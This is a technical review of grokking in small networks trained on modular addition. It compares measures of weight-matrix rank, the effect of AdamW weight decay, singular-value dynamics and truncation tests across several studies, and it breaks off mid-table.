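# Falling rank of weights and embeddings during grokking

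## Grokking, singular values and the measures of rank

In grokking, a neural network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. It answers all its training examples correctly early on, but keeps failing on unseen examples for thousands more steps. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it starts to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small networks on tables of arithmetic.

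Around the time a network generalizes late in training, its weight matrices (the arrays of numbers that training adjusts) often become close to low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their size. Researchers disagree about how the two changes are related. The fall in rank could contribute to the late generalization or follow from it, or both could come from something else, such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Some of the disagreement is about measurement, because "rank" in this literature refers to at least five quantities, which can fall at different times in the same run.

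### The standard task

Most studies use modular addition. In addition modulo 97, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must output their sum, minus 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 60 and 50 give 13. The 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs form a table. The experimenter trains the network on about 30% of the entries, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 12 is next to 13. Random guessing is right about 1% of the time.

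In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained networks on this task from 30 random starting points, using 2,822 training pairs. Twenty-nine of the 30 networks grokked. Each of the 29 memorized its training pairs within 250 steps (a step is one small adjustment of all the weights), but reached 95% test accuracy only between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold. Mehendale and Chopra set the threshold at 95%, and Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, sets it at 90%. Power and colleagues timed their runs to 99%. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, test accuracy 500 steps before the 95% mark already averaged 82%, so a 90% threshold would typically move the onset by a few hundred steps at most.

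The 30% split matters more. Power and colleagues measured the delay on another table, the composition of permutations of five objects. With 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves rise nearly together, so there is little delay to study. In their most extreme run, on division modulo 97 with half the table and no weight decay, the network fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to generalize. On some tables, the networks never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training data, even when it included 95% of the entries.

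### The network and its matrices

The usual network is a single-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out the design that many later studies copy. They worked modulo 113. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Attention then carries information from the positions of the two numbers to that of the equals sign, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, processes the result. The unembedding matrix converts the output into a score for every possible answer.

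Mehendale and Chopra give these matrix shapes for addition modulo 97. The number of independent directions in a matrix can't exceed the length of its shorter side, which determines the values in the last column.

| Matrix | Role | Shape | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A vector for each of the 97 numbers | 97 × 128 | 97 |
| Attention query, key and value | How much one position draws on another, and what it takes | 128 × 32 in each of four heads | 32 per head |
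| Attention output | Return of the result to the 128-number vector | 128 × 128 | 128 |
| MLP input | Feed to 512 hidden units | 128 × 512 | 128 |
| MLP output | Return from the hidden units | 512 × 128 | 128 |
| Unembedding | A score for each answer (and for the equals sign) | 128 × 98 | 98 |

Studies differ in which matrices they track. Mehendale and Chopra mainly use the MLP input matrix to date the fall in rank, and Truong uses the embedding. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, examine all the weight matrices. Some experiments use networks without attention. Truong's main network is an MLP on top of a learned embedding, while Mehendale and Chopra's second network has no embedding, and its first layer takes both numbers directly as input.

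We have good reason to expect a low-rank result on this task, because the solution that generalizes is known to have a compact form in which numbers are points on circles. Nanda and colleagues analysed trained networks and found that the embedding places each number a at an angle proportional to a, so that a full turn corresponds to the modulus. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and any angle that passes a full turn wraps around, which subtracts 97 automatically. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles, and the unembedding gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. The network does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency, meaning the number of turns the points make as a runs through all its values. It needs several because the right answer would barely outscore its neighbours on a single circle, whereas the scores from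 different circles add up only at the right answer. Each circle needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, and the network uses only a handful of circles.

### Singular values

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector, and the singular value decomposition splits this action into independent parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors u₁, u₂, and so on. The matrix turns an input along vᵢ into an output along uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. These factors are the singular values, which are never negative and are listed in descending order. A 128 × 512 matrix has 128 of them. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the squares measure how the matrix's total size is divided among directions. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest matrix of rank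 k.

A freshly initialized matrix holds random numbers, and its singular values are broadly similar in size. A matrix that encoded only a few circles would have a few large singular values and many near zero. The rank measures are meant to track the change from the first state to the second.

### What weight decay does in one step

Nearly all of these experiments train with AdamW, an optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. One step reads

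W(new) = (1 − ηλ) W − η D,

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient and D the direction that the optimizer computes from recent gradients, that is, from how the error changes as each weight changes. The point of the design is that the shrinking stands apart from D. In the older practice programmers added a penalty on squared weights to the error itself. The Adam optimizer then scaled the pull of that penalty along with everything else, and weights with large typical gradients shrank less than others. Under AdamW every weight loses the same fraction.

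The standard settings are a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1. PyTorch multiplies the two, a convention that *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) writes out, so each step multiplies the weights by 0.999. In Loshchilov and Hutter's notation, which does not multiply λ by the base learning rate, a decay of 1 would erase the weights in one step. At 0.999 per step, a weight that gets no gradient updates loses half its size in about 690 steps and nine tenths in about 2,300. By step 4,000, as Mehendale and Chopra note, the initial weights are down to 2%.

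Multiplying a matrix by 0.999 multiplies every singular value by 0.999 and leaves their proportions unchanged. A step of weight decay alone therefore shrinks the matrix without changing its effective rank, or any other measure that depends only on those proportions. Rank falls because the gradient term offsets the decay in some directions, by adding back about a thousandth of their size per step, while directions that receive little or no gradient shrink toward zero.

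Some of this fading is unrelated to grokking. Random initial weights spread over all directions. As they decay, the effective rank of Mehendale and Chopra's MLP input matrix drops to a plateau at about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network generalizes. Mehendale and Chopra therefore start measuring only after step 4,000. Comparing the first step with the last would include this early drop in the grokking transition.

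*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compares ordinary weight decay, which multiplies each singular value by a constant, with a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which subtracts a constant from each one at every step. If the gradient does not sustain a singular value of 0.1, a hundred steps of ordinary decay at 0.999 reduce it to about 0.09, while a hundred subtractions of 0.001 reduce it to zero. The same subtractions reduce a singular value of 1 only to 0.9. The nuclear-norm penalty therefore lowers rank directly, while ordinary weight decay does so only in combination with the gradient.

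### Measures of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is almost useless for trained networks, because random initialization makes every singular value positive and repeatedly multiplying the weights by 0.999 never reduces one to zero. A common alternative is to count the singular values above a fixed cutoff, which *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of low-rank training methods, calls threshold rank. This count depends on the cutoff and can drop abruptly when many singular values fall below it at once.

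The other measures are continuous and are based on the idea of effective dimensionality. In a tutorial on the subject, Del Giudice (2020) describes it as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the given structure. All four measures below return k when k singular values are equal and the others are zero, but they differ when the nonzero singular values are unequal.

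Effective rank comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of rank that an optimizer could lower gradually. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …. The entropy of the shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(H). It lies between 1 and the exact rank, and rescaling or rotating the matrix doesn't change it. One of Roy and Vetterli's examples is a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, its singular values are 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01, so its exact rank is still 4 but its effective rank is about 1.5.

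Truong uses a variant that squares the singular values before computing each one's share of the total, and notes that this differs from Roy and Vetterli's definition. The variant keeps continuity with earlier work on the complexity of grokking networks. Both versions are called "effective rank".

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, Σσᵢ² / σ₁². It is easy to compute, but a single large singular value can dominate it. Andriianov and colleagues point out that stable rank can stay near one while many directions remain active. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of size 1 has a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank of about 88. They also preferred effective rank because a language model kept its quality when they cut its matrices down to their effective rank, but degraded sharply when they cut further.

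*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) gives the participation ratio as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. These eigenvalues measure how much a set of vectors varies along each direction. For a weight matrix, the squared singular values replace the eigenvalues.

These four measures differ only in how heavily they count the large singular values, so they always come in the same order, though two can be equal. Stable rank is the lowest, followed by the participation ratio, the squared variant and effective rank.

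Yunis and colleagues use the name effective rank for a different quantity. Their equations give the entropy H itself, without the exponential, and divide it by the full rank R of the matrix. This "normalized effective rank" has a maximum of ln(R)/R, rather than 1, when all singular values are equal. The maximum is 0.038 for a matrix with 128 directions and 0.047 for one with 97. A value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the matrix uses 3% of its directions. The logarithm also makes a large fall in the number of directions look small.

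Finally, confusion can arise because papers measure the spectra of different objects. Some use weight matrices, while others use activations, the vectors that a network computes internally for given inputs. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that its "spectral entropy" describes the covariance of activations, whereas DeMoss and colleagues, in earlier work on grokking, use the same term for weight matrices. The formula for stable rank also varies. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* squares covariance eigenvalues, which already correspond to squared singular values, so the leading direction counts even more heavily.

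### One matrix, several dates

A made-up matrix shows how much the choice of rank measure matters. It has 128 singular values, all starting at 1. The gradient holds eight at 1 but does not maintain the other 120, which are each multiplied by 0.999 at every step. They reach 0.1 after about 2,300 steps and 0.01 after about 4,600.

| Measure | Start | The 120 at 0.1 (step 2,300) | The 120 at 0.01 (step 4,600) |
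|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Effective rank | 128 | 80 | 17 |
| Squared variant | 128 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Participation ratio | 128 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Stable rank | 128 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Entropy divided by 128 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.022 |

In the middle column, the singular values add up to 8 + 120 × 0.1 = 20, so each large one has a share of 0.05 and each small one a share of 0.005. The entropy is 4.38, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 80. It is this high because the 120 small values together hold 60% of the total. If the singular values are squared first, the sum is 8 + 120 × 0.01 = 9.2, the small ones hold only 13% of it, and the effective rank is 17. Stable rank equals the sum of squares, 9.2, because the largest singular value is 1. On Yunis and colleagues' scale, the entropy has fallen by only a tenth.

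Effective rank does reach 17, but some 2,300 steps later, when the small values reach 0.01. The two readings match exactly because squaring 0.1 gives 0.01. In this matrix, effective rank always takes twice as many steps as the squared variant to reach a given reading. The same is true of the steepest fall, which some studies use to date the drop. It comes at about step 2,400 for effective rank and about step 1,200 for the squared variant, while stable rank falls fastest at the first step. These dates all come from the same matrix and training run, and only the measure differs. The gaps between them are several times larger than the few hundred steps that separate a 90% from a 95% accuracy threshold.

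Real spectra have singular values of every size, and gradients keep increasing some of the small ones, so the 2,300 steps are an illustration and can't be used to correct a published result. But the measures do disagree on real networks. Truong compared embeddings at the onset of grokking with the same embeddings after much longer training, on modular addition with ordinary weight decay. The value at onset was 2.5 to 2.6 times the final value by the squared variant, 2.2 times by the participation ratio, and 1.4 to 1.7 times by stable rank.

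## Training runs in which rank falls as test accuracy rises

The most direct way to look for a link between rank and generalization is to record a network's singular values during normal training. Yunis and colleagues did this with the single-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, slightly changing how it encodes position. They trained it on modular addition in four settings and plotted the error on unseen pairs, the singular values of the first attention matrix and the normalized entropy of every weight matrix.

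| Share of the table in the training set | Weight decay | Unseen pairs | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | No generalization within the training budget | No low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1.0 | Sudden generalization after a delay (grokking) | Sudden fall in all matrices |
| 70% | None | Gradual generalization | Lower than in the run that failed to generalize |
| 90% | None | Generalization together with the fall in rank | Low from early in training |

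The 70% run uses the settings from Thilak and colleagues (2022), who saw a form of grokking without weight decay, driven by recurring instabilities they called slingshots. Their plot had a logarithmic time axis, which makes a slow improvement late in training look abrupt. Yunis and colleagues used a linear axis, on which the improvement is much less sudden than in the run with weight decay.

For the grokking run, Yunis and colleagues write that the drop in validation loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior". In a run with the same 30% of the data but no weight decay, neither change occurred. The three runs that generalized all ended with lower-rank weights than the one that didn't.

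Low rank accompanied generalization in all four settings, but in each comparison something else changed too. The two 30% runs differed in weight decay, which could lower the rank and improve the accuracy through separate mechanisms. The 70% and 90% runs show that the association doesn't depend on weight decay, but they had more data. More data makes the addition rule easier to find, and the rule has a compact form, so the low rank could be a by-product of finding it. Yunis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that low-rank weights follow from the solution that Nanda and colleagues had already found.

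Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which updates this work, suggests that the network first memorizes and that weight decay then pushes it toward generalization by lowering the rank. The curves fit that account, but they would look much the same if the network found the circles for some other reason and the directions it no longer used then shrank. Mehendale and Chopra try to settle which explanation is right with an intervention that caps the rank during training.

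### How closely the two changes coincide

"Precisely" is a strong word for the timing these plots can show. Yunis and colleagues averaged every curve over three random starting points. Runs varied little in most of their experiments, but the grokking runs generalized at different times. Averaging such runs hides short lags between the rise in accuracy and the fall in rank. Suppose accuracy jumps at steps 7,000, 10,000 and 15,000 in three runs, and rank falls 400 steps later in each. Average accuracy then rises, and average rank falls, in three stages spread over 8,000 steps, and a shift of 400 steps between the two curves is hard to see. In the thesis, Yunis moved the averaged curves to an appendix because the runs converge at different times. The main text shows a single run, which avoids the blurring but leaves one run as the main illustration.

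The measure of rank also matters. The entropy measure used by Yunis and colleagues responds late and weakly, as it did for the made-up matrix in the previous section, so two curves that coincide under it might be far apart under another measure. Dating the fall requires an explicit rule. Truong's, for example, picks the first step after the onset at which effective rank has completed at least 90% of its remaining drop to its final level. Studies that use such rules find lags (see the section on timing in weights and embeddings).

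The order of events may also depend on the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tracked a related quantity, the share of a weight matrix's movement during training that lies along a single line. This share began to fall before generalization on modular arithmetic and on tracking nested brackets. On SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, it fell only afterwards. The share describes the path of the weights, not the rank of the matrix, and a path along one line can end at a full-rank matrix. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a general order from modular addition alone.

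### Low rank with large weights

The 90% run is also relevant to a rival explanation, that the total size of the weights determines whether a network generalizes. Most singular values in the grokked network were near zero. The network trained on 90% of the table without weight decay had many above 1, and its largest was greater than any in the grokked network. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, was therefore much higher, but it also generalized.

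Both networks can have low effective rank because the measure depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. Weight decay shrinks the small ones; without it, they remain, but the large ones can outgrow them. A matrix with eight singular values of 10 and 120 of 1 has an effective rank of 80, the same as a matrix with eight of 1 and 120 of 0.1, although the first matrix's norm is ten times as large.

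Yunis and colleagues use Occam's razor to link low rank to generalization, since a solution with fewer dimensions is simpler. That makes low rank a plausible sign of a general rule, but the argument doesn't establish how low the rank has to be for a given task. They also say that they lack a precise understanding of how low rank relates to generalization, and warn that "high-rank solutions might also generalize".

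### Alignment between neighbouring matrices

The output directions u₁, u₂, … of one matrix need not match the input directions v′₁, v′₂, … of the next. Yunis and colleagues measured how well the two sets match by computing

Aᵢⱼ = |uᵢ · v′ⱼ|,

which is 1 when the two directions lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions score about 0.07 on average. The entries with i = j compare the strongest direction of one matrix with the strongest of the next, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. Yunis and colleagues plotted the first 100 of these entries over time.

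In the grokking run, the embedding and the first attention matrix began to align early in training. The alignment started among directions with mid-sized singular values and moved up toward those with the largest. Yunis and colleagues conclude that the final low-rank solution emerges gradually from the middle of the spectrum. If that is right, the directions that carry the general solution start with mid-sized singular values and overtake others. Effective rank can miss this change in order because it depends on the sizes of the singular values, not on which directions they belong to. A matrix can therefore be changing before the jump in accuracy even if its effective rank stays flat.

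The thesis adds a second case of grokking, a 12-layer MLP that learns to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. Its weight matrices also became low-rank when it generalized, but the alignment didn't climb through the spectrum as it had in the transformer. (Fan and colleagues had used the same set-up to study the rank of the network's activations, which a later section covers.) This case matters because digit recognition has no known compact formula like the circles for modular addition. The fall in rank is therefore not limited to arithmetic, though the way the directions rearrange themselves may be.

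### True and random labels

If memorized solutions need more directions than general ones, the difference should also appear in networks that can only memorize. Zhang and colleagues had shown earlier that ordinary networks can learn completely random labels. Yunis and colleagues repeated this with a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one version on the true labels and another on random ones, for 300 passes through the data. They kept the learning rate constant because networks with random labels converge late, and a falling rate would have affected the two versions differently.

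Both versions reached zero training error. The middle layers had low rank with the true labels and much higher rank with the random ones. Neighbouring layers aligned with each other in both cases, but stayed aligned only with the true labels. Neither effect needed weight decay. In the thesis, Yunis reports similar results for VGG-16, an image classifier, and for an LSTM (a recurrent network) trained on speech, although the contrast was weaker in VGG-16 and the LSTM never fitted the random labels completely.

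This comparison avoids one weakness of the four addition runs because both sides use the same architecture, optimizer and amount of data, but the labels differ. Photographs of ships have common features that a network can encode once and reuse, while it has to store random labels case by case. The result shows that rank reflects how much shared structure the network has found. In grokking, the labels follow a rule from the start, but the network still memorizes them first. Experiments with random labels can't establish whether that memorizing solution has high rank for the same reason, or whether lowering its rank would help the network find the rule.

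### Larger networks

Yunis and colleagues then recorded the singular values of weight matrices in four networks with common training settings: VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a UNet that generates images of handwritten digits, an LSTM for speech recognition and a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Effective rank fell in nearly all weight matrices in all four networks, by amounts that varied by layer. The largest singular values grew disproportionately fast.

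The falls in rank were milder than in grokking, and there was no sudden switch from memorization to generalization. Rank did change sharply in VGG-16, but Yunis and colleagues attribute this to the training schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten at fixed points. An abrupt drop in rank can therefore come from the optimizer's settings.

They also checked whether the large singular values were the useful ones. At each stage of training, they removed half of the singular values from every matrix except the last and tested the network without retraining it. When they kept the larger half, all four networks performed close to their full versions, even though small errors in many layers could have added up.

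Yunis and colleagues observed the growth of a few dominant singular values in these networks, even though alignment between layers was weak. Some of the theory explains this growth by assuming that neighbouring layers are aligned from the start, so the mechanism in practical networks probably differs from the one in the theory.

The four networks follow published recipes that work well, so the records show that falling rank is normal in successful training. Because none of the runs failed to generalize, the records can't show whether the fall distinguishes success from failure. The thesis uses runs with different amounts of weight decay, covered in a later section, to argue that lower rank tends to help, but only up to a point. A network whose rank falls too far can no longer do its task. Language models may need many directions just to remember rare words.

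### The embedding, the first layer and their product

The networks in these experiments contain several matrices, and their ranks can change differently. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer MLP that receives an expression such as a + b = as four symbols. They separately tracked the ranks of the embedding matrix E, the first-layer matrix W that follows it, and the product EW.

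They singled out the embedding because removing it also removed the delay before generalization. With an embedding, the network memorized the training data first and generalized later. When they instead gave an MLP the two numbers as plain quantities, training and validation accuracy on modular addition rose together. Removing the embedding also gives the network the numerical order of the inputs, so this comparison changes two things at once, but it suggests that the delay is related to learning the embedding.

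AlQuabeh and colleagues compared ordinary Adam at a weight decay of 0.001, Adam at 0.005, and a version of Adam with a higher learning rate for the embedding. The three quantities behaved differently:

- The rank of W fell early, while the network was fitting its training data. It then stayed level, and fell again at about the time of grokking.
- The rank of E remained largely stable throughout.
- The rank of EW fell in all three set-ups.

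The first of the two falls in the rank of W came while the network was still memorizing, so not every drop in rank is a sign of generalization. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, a similar early fall came from the decay of the initial weights. Here the decay coefficient is a thousandth of the standard one, so the early fall more likely comes from a few directions that grew quickly as the network fitted its data.

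The rank of EW can fall while the rank of E stays the same, because the rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor but can be far below both. Suppose E has 97 equally strong directions and W passes on only eight of them. Then EW has rank 8, and the rest of the network receives only eight dimensions of information about each symbol. A researcher who tracked only the rank of E would miss this compression.

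An embedding can also change while its rank stays stable. AlQuabeh and colleagues found clear peaks at particular frequencies in the embeddings of networks trained on modular addition, as expected if the numbers lie on circles. Such peaks can coexist with a high rank if they rise above a broad background, as the eight strong directions did in the made-up matrix. AlQuabeh and colleagues plot a quantity they call "rank" but give no formula for it, so we can't tell how sensitive it was to such a background.

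In Truong's MLP, by contrast, the embedding's own effective rank fell by more than half after grokking began. The two studies differ in the optimizer (AdamW against Adam), in the modulus and possibly in how they measure rank, and neither tested which difference is responsible. A network can evidently grok without its embedding's rank falling, but the rank does fall under some training settings.

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that rank alone doesn't explain when grokking begins. Their evidence is that the product EW lost rank in every set-up, but the ranks kept changing after generalization only with the higher embedding learning rate. Runs with the same accuracy outcome can therefore have different rank curves. This doesn't rule out that the rank of EW must fall somewhat before the network can generalize.

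### When test accuracy later collapses

Most grokking experiments stop soon after the network generalizes. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained for longer and found that test accuracy can later fall while training accuracy stays perfect, which they call anti-grokking. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay and with initial weights eight times the usual size. Its test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and later dropped to around 50%. They also trained a single-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, and its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%.

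Prakash and Martin describe each spectrum by an exponent α. They fit a curve proportional to λ^(−α) to the upper end of the distribution of a matrix's squared singular values, where λ is a squared singular value. A low α means that the distribution has a long tail, with a few values far larger than the rest. A longer tail usually goes with a lower effective rank, although α does not measure rank itself. The theory behind their method predicts the best generalization near α = 2.

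Prakash and Martin also shuffle the entries of each matrix at random and compute the spectrum again. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the entries are arranged but keeps their values. If an unusually large eigenvalue survives, it must come from the sizes of the entries, typically from a few very large ones. They call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap.

| Measurement | Before generalization | Near peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
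|---|---|---|---|
| Digit MLP: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition transformer: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition transformer: α of the embedding | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Addition transformer: average traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Addition transformer: share of the embedding in three circles | 28% | 89% | 12% |

The shares in the last row are calculated from the frequency strengths that Prakash and Martin report for single snapshots of the network, at test accuracies of 13%, 100% and 60%. If strength were spread evenly over all frequencies, the same three circles would hold about 5%.

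In the digit MLP, the spectrum became steadily more top-heavy as test accuracy rose, and continued to do so as accuracy fell. The first layer's strongest input direction changed from noise to a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and then to a shape like the digit 8. Prakash and Martin interpret this as the network memorizing particular training images. With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy declined only slightly after its peak and then held steady.

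The addition transformer behaved differently. Its average α came close to 2 at peak accuracy and then rose again, although Prakash and Martin caution that the traps can make this fitted exponent unreliable. The frequency shares are easier to interpret. The six directions needed for three circles held nearly nine tenths of the embedding's squared norm at peak accuracy, and about an eighth after the collapse.

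Prakash and Martin also report "rank collapse" in the embedding at this late stage, though they infer it from an excess of near-zero eigenvalues after shuffling rather than measuring the trained embedding's effective rank directly. Rank collapse can occur alongside the wider spread over frequencies. If a few entries grow enormous, one or two rows dominate the embedding, and its rank is low. A single dominant row is also spread evenly over all frequencies. Such an embedding could have as low a rank as the embedding at peak accuracy, but its strongest directions would single out individual numbers instead of placing all of them on circles.

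## How many directions the trained network uses

For modular addition, an experimenter can work out from the circles how many directions a general solution needs, then delete the others from a trained network and see whether it still works. This is a more direct test of whether the network has found the addition rule than the rank of a matrix, which isn't enough evidence on its own.

### Two directions per frequency

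Suppose an embedding places the numbers 0 to 96 on one circle of frequency w. The vector for the number a is then

E(a) = cos(2πwa/97) p + sin(2πwa/97) q,

where p and q are fixed vectors of 128 numbers. Every row of the embedding matrix is a mixture of p and q, so the matrix has rank 2. The cosine alone would not be enough, because it has the same value for a and 97 − a, and because adding angles takes both functions:

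cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Rotating the circle adds no directions, since cos(α + φ) is a linear combination of cos α and sin α. Each additional frequency adds its own p and q, so F frequencies give rank 2F. The unembedding also has rank 2F, because it needs the cosine and sine of each possible answer at each frequency.

There are 48 different frequencies modulo 97, because w and 97 − w trace the same circle in opposite directions. Each frequency takes two directions, so using all of them takes 96, and a constant brings the total to 97, the full rank of the embedding. The solution is therefore low-rank only if the network uses few frequencies.

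A few are enough to widen the right answer's narrow lead on a single circle, where it scores 1 and its nearest rivals score cos(2π/97) = 0.998. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for m frequencies chosen at random and n possible answers. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

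m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The right answer scores m, so δ is the gap as a fraction of the top score. For n = 97 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of success and six give at least 90%. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found the same slow growth in trained transformers and MLPs.

Adding more frequencies still widens the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores. With all 48, the right answer scores 48 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. In a network with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest possible margin uses every frequency, so a preference for wide margins doesn't by itself favour low rank.

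Trained networks that have an embedding settle on a few frequencies. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, about four frequencies hold 90% of the embedding's squared size, which predicts about 8 directions, at two per frequency. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found the same relation in a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. Trained on addition modulo 113, the network used six frequencies, and its embedding and unembedding each needed 12 directions for perfect accuracy. The unembedding's 12 directions formed six pairs, one for each frequency. In further runs, trained on between 30% and 70% of the table, the networks used six to eight frequencies, and these two matrices always needed twice as many directions. The matrix that carries the network's state from one symbol to the next doesn't follow this rule and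 needed 32 directions.

### Four directions per frequency

An MLP without an embedding receives the two numbers as separate lists of 97 entries, each with a single 1 that marks the number (a one-hot input). Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first number and another for the second. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives explicit weights with which such a network can add modulo a prime p:

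- for the first number a, cos(2πwa/p + φ₁)
- for the second number b, cos(2πwb/p + φ₂)
- for the answer c, cos(2πwc/p + φ₁ + φ₂).

Each unit has its own random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. Because the two phases vary independently, the first layer needs four directions per frequency, one each for the cosine and sine of a and the cosine and sine of b. In a transformer, both numbers pass through the same embedding, so they share two directions per frequency.

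Giving both numbers the same phase would save two directions, but in a network whose hidden units square their input, the terms that involve only a or only b would no longer average out. They would add false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs show no sign of using the same phase for both numbers, since the differences between the two phases were spread almost evenly around the circle.

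One-hot MLPs also use far more frequencies. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each hidden unit of two-layer networks trained on the full table ended with one frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly across all frequencies. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, which saw only part of the table, spread 99% of the first layer's squared size over about 45 of the 48 frequencies. At four directions per frequency, that would take 180 directions, but the network has only 128 hidden units, so its first-layer matrix can't have a rank above 128. The matrix is essentially full rank, and the network still answers every test pair correctly, an example of the high-rank generalization that Yunis and colleagues had allowed for.

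These MLPs learned the same solution in different orientations, so their high rank doesn't mean that they memorized the table. The dominant frequencies differed between runs from different starting points, but Mehendale and Chopra could rotate the hidden activations of one network so that the output layer of another decoded them with 96% accuracy, compared with 1% without the rotation. For a network trained on random labels, accuracy stayed at about 1% even with the rotation.

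McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. MLPs with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned all the frequencies, while adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number. The task was the same in each case, so low rank depends on the network as well as the task.

### Two networks and a truncation test

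Mehendale and Chopra compared the two architectures on addition modulo 97.

| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two one-hot lists | Two numbers and an equals sign, through an embedding |
| Hidden units | 128, which square their input | 512, after four attention heads |
| Loss | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Share of the table in the training set | 35% | 30% |
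| Training steps | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Runs that grokked | 15 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Average onset (95% test accuracy) | 12,633 | 11,914 |

Mean squared error is lowest when the output is exactly 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else, while cross-entropy falls as the network scores the right answer further above the others. Squaring a sum of cosines suits this task because the result contains the product cos α cos β, which angle addition requires.

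For comparison, Mehendale and Chopra also trained five MLPs on shuffled labels and six transformers with weaker weight decay. The six transformers memorized their training data without generalizing, as did the one failed run in the table.

Their test takes one trained matrix, keeps its k strongest singular directions, deletes the rest and leaves every other matrix unchanged. They then looked for the smallest adequate k by two criteria. The accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the network's test accuracy. The output count is the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10% of their original values:

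‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖,

where f lists the outputs for all test inputs and f_k lists them after the truncation. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtracted each input's average score, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

### The transformer needs about a tenth of its directions

In the transformers that grokked, the two criteria agree closely.

| Matrix | Highest possible rank | Accuracy count, end of training | Output count, 3,000 steps after onset | Output count, runs that never generalized |
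|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 97 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 23–38 |
| MLP input | 128 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 26–37 |
| MLP output | 128 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 48–69 |
| Unembedding | 98 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 53–83 |

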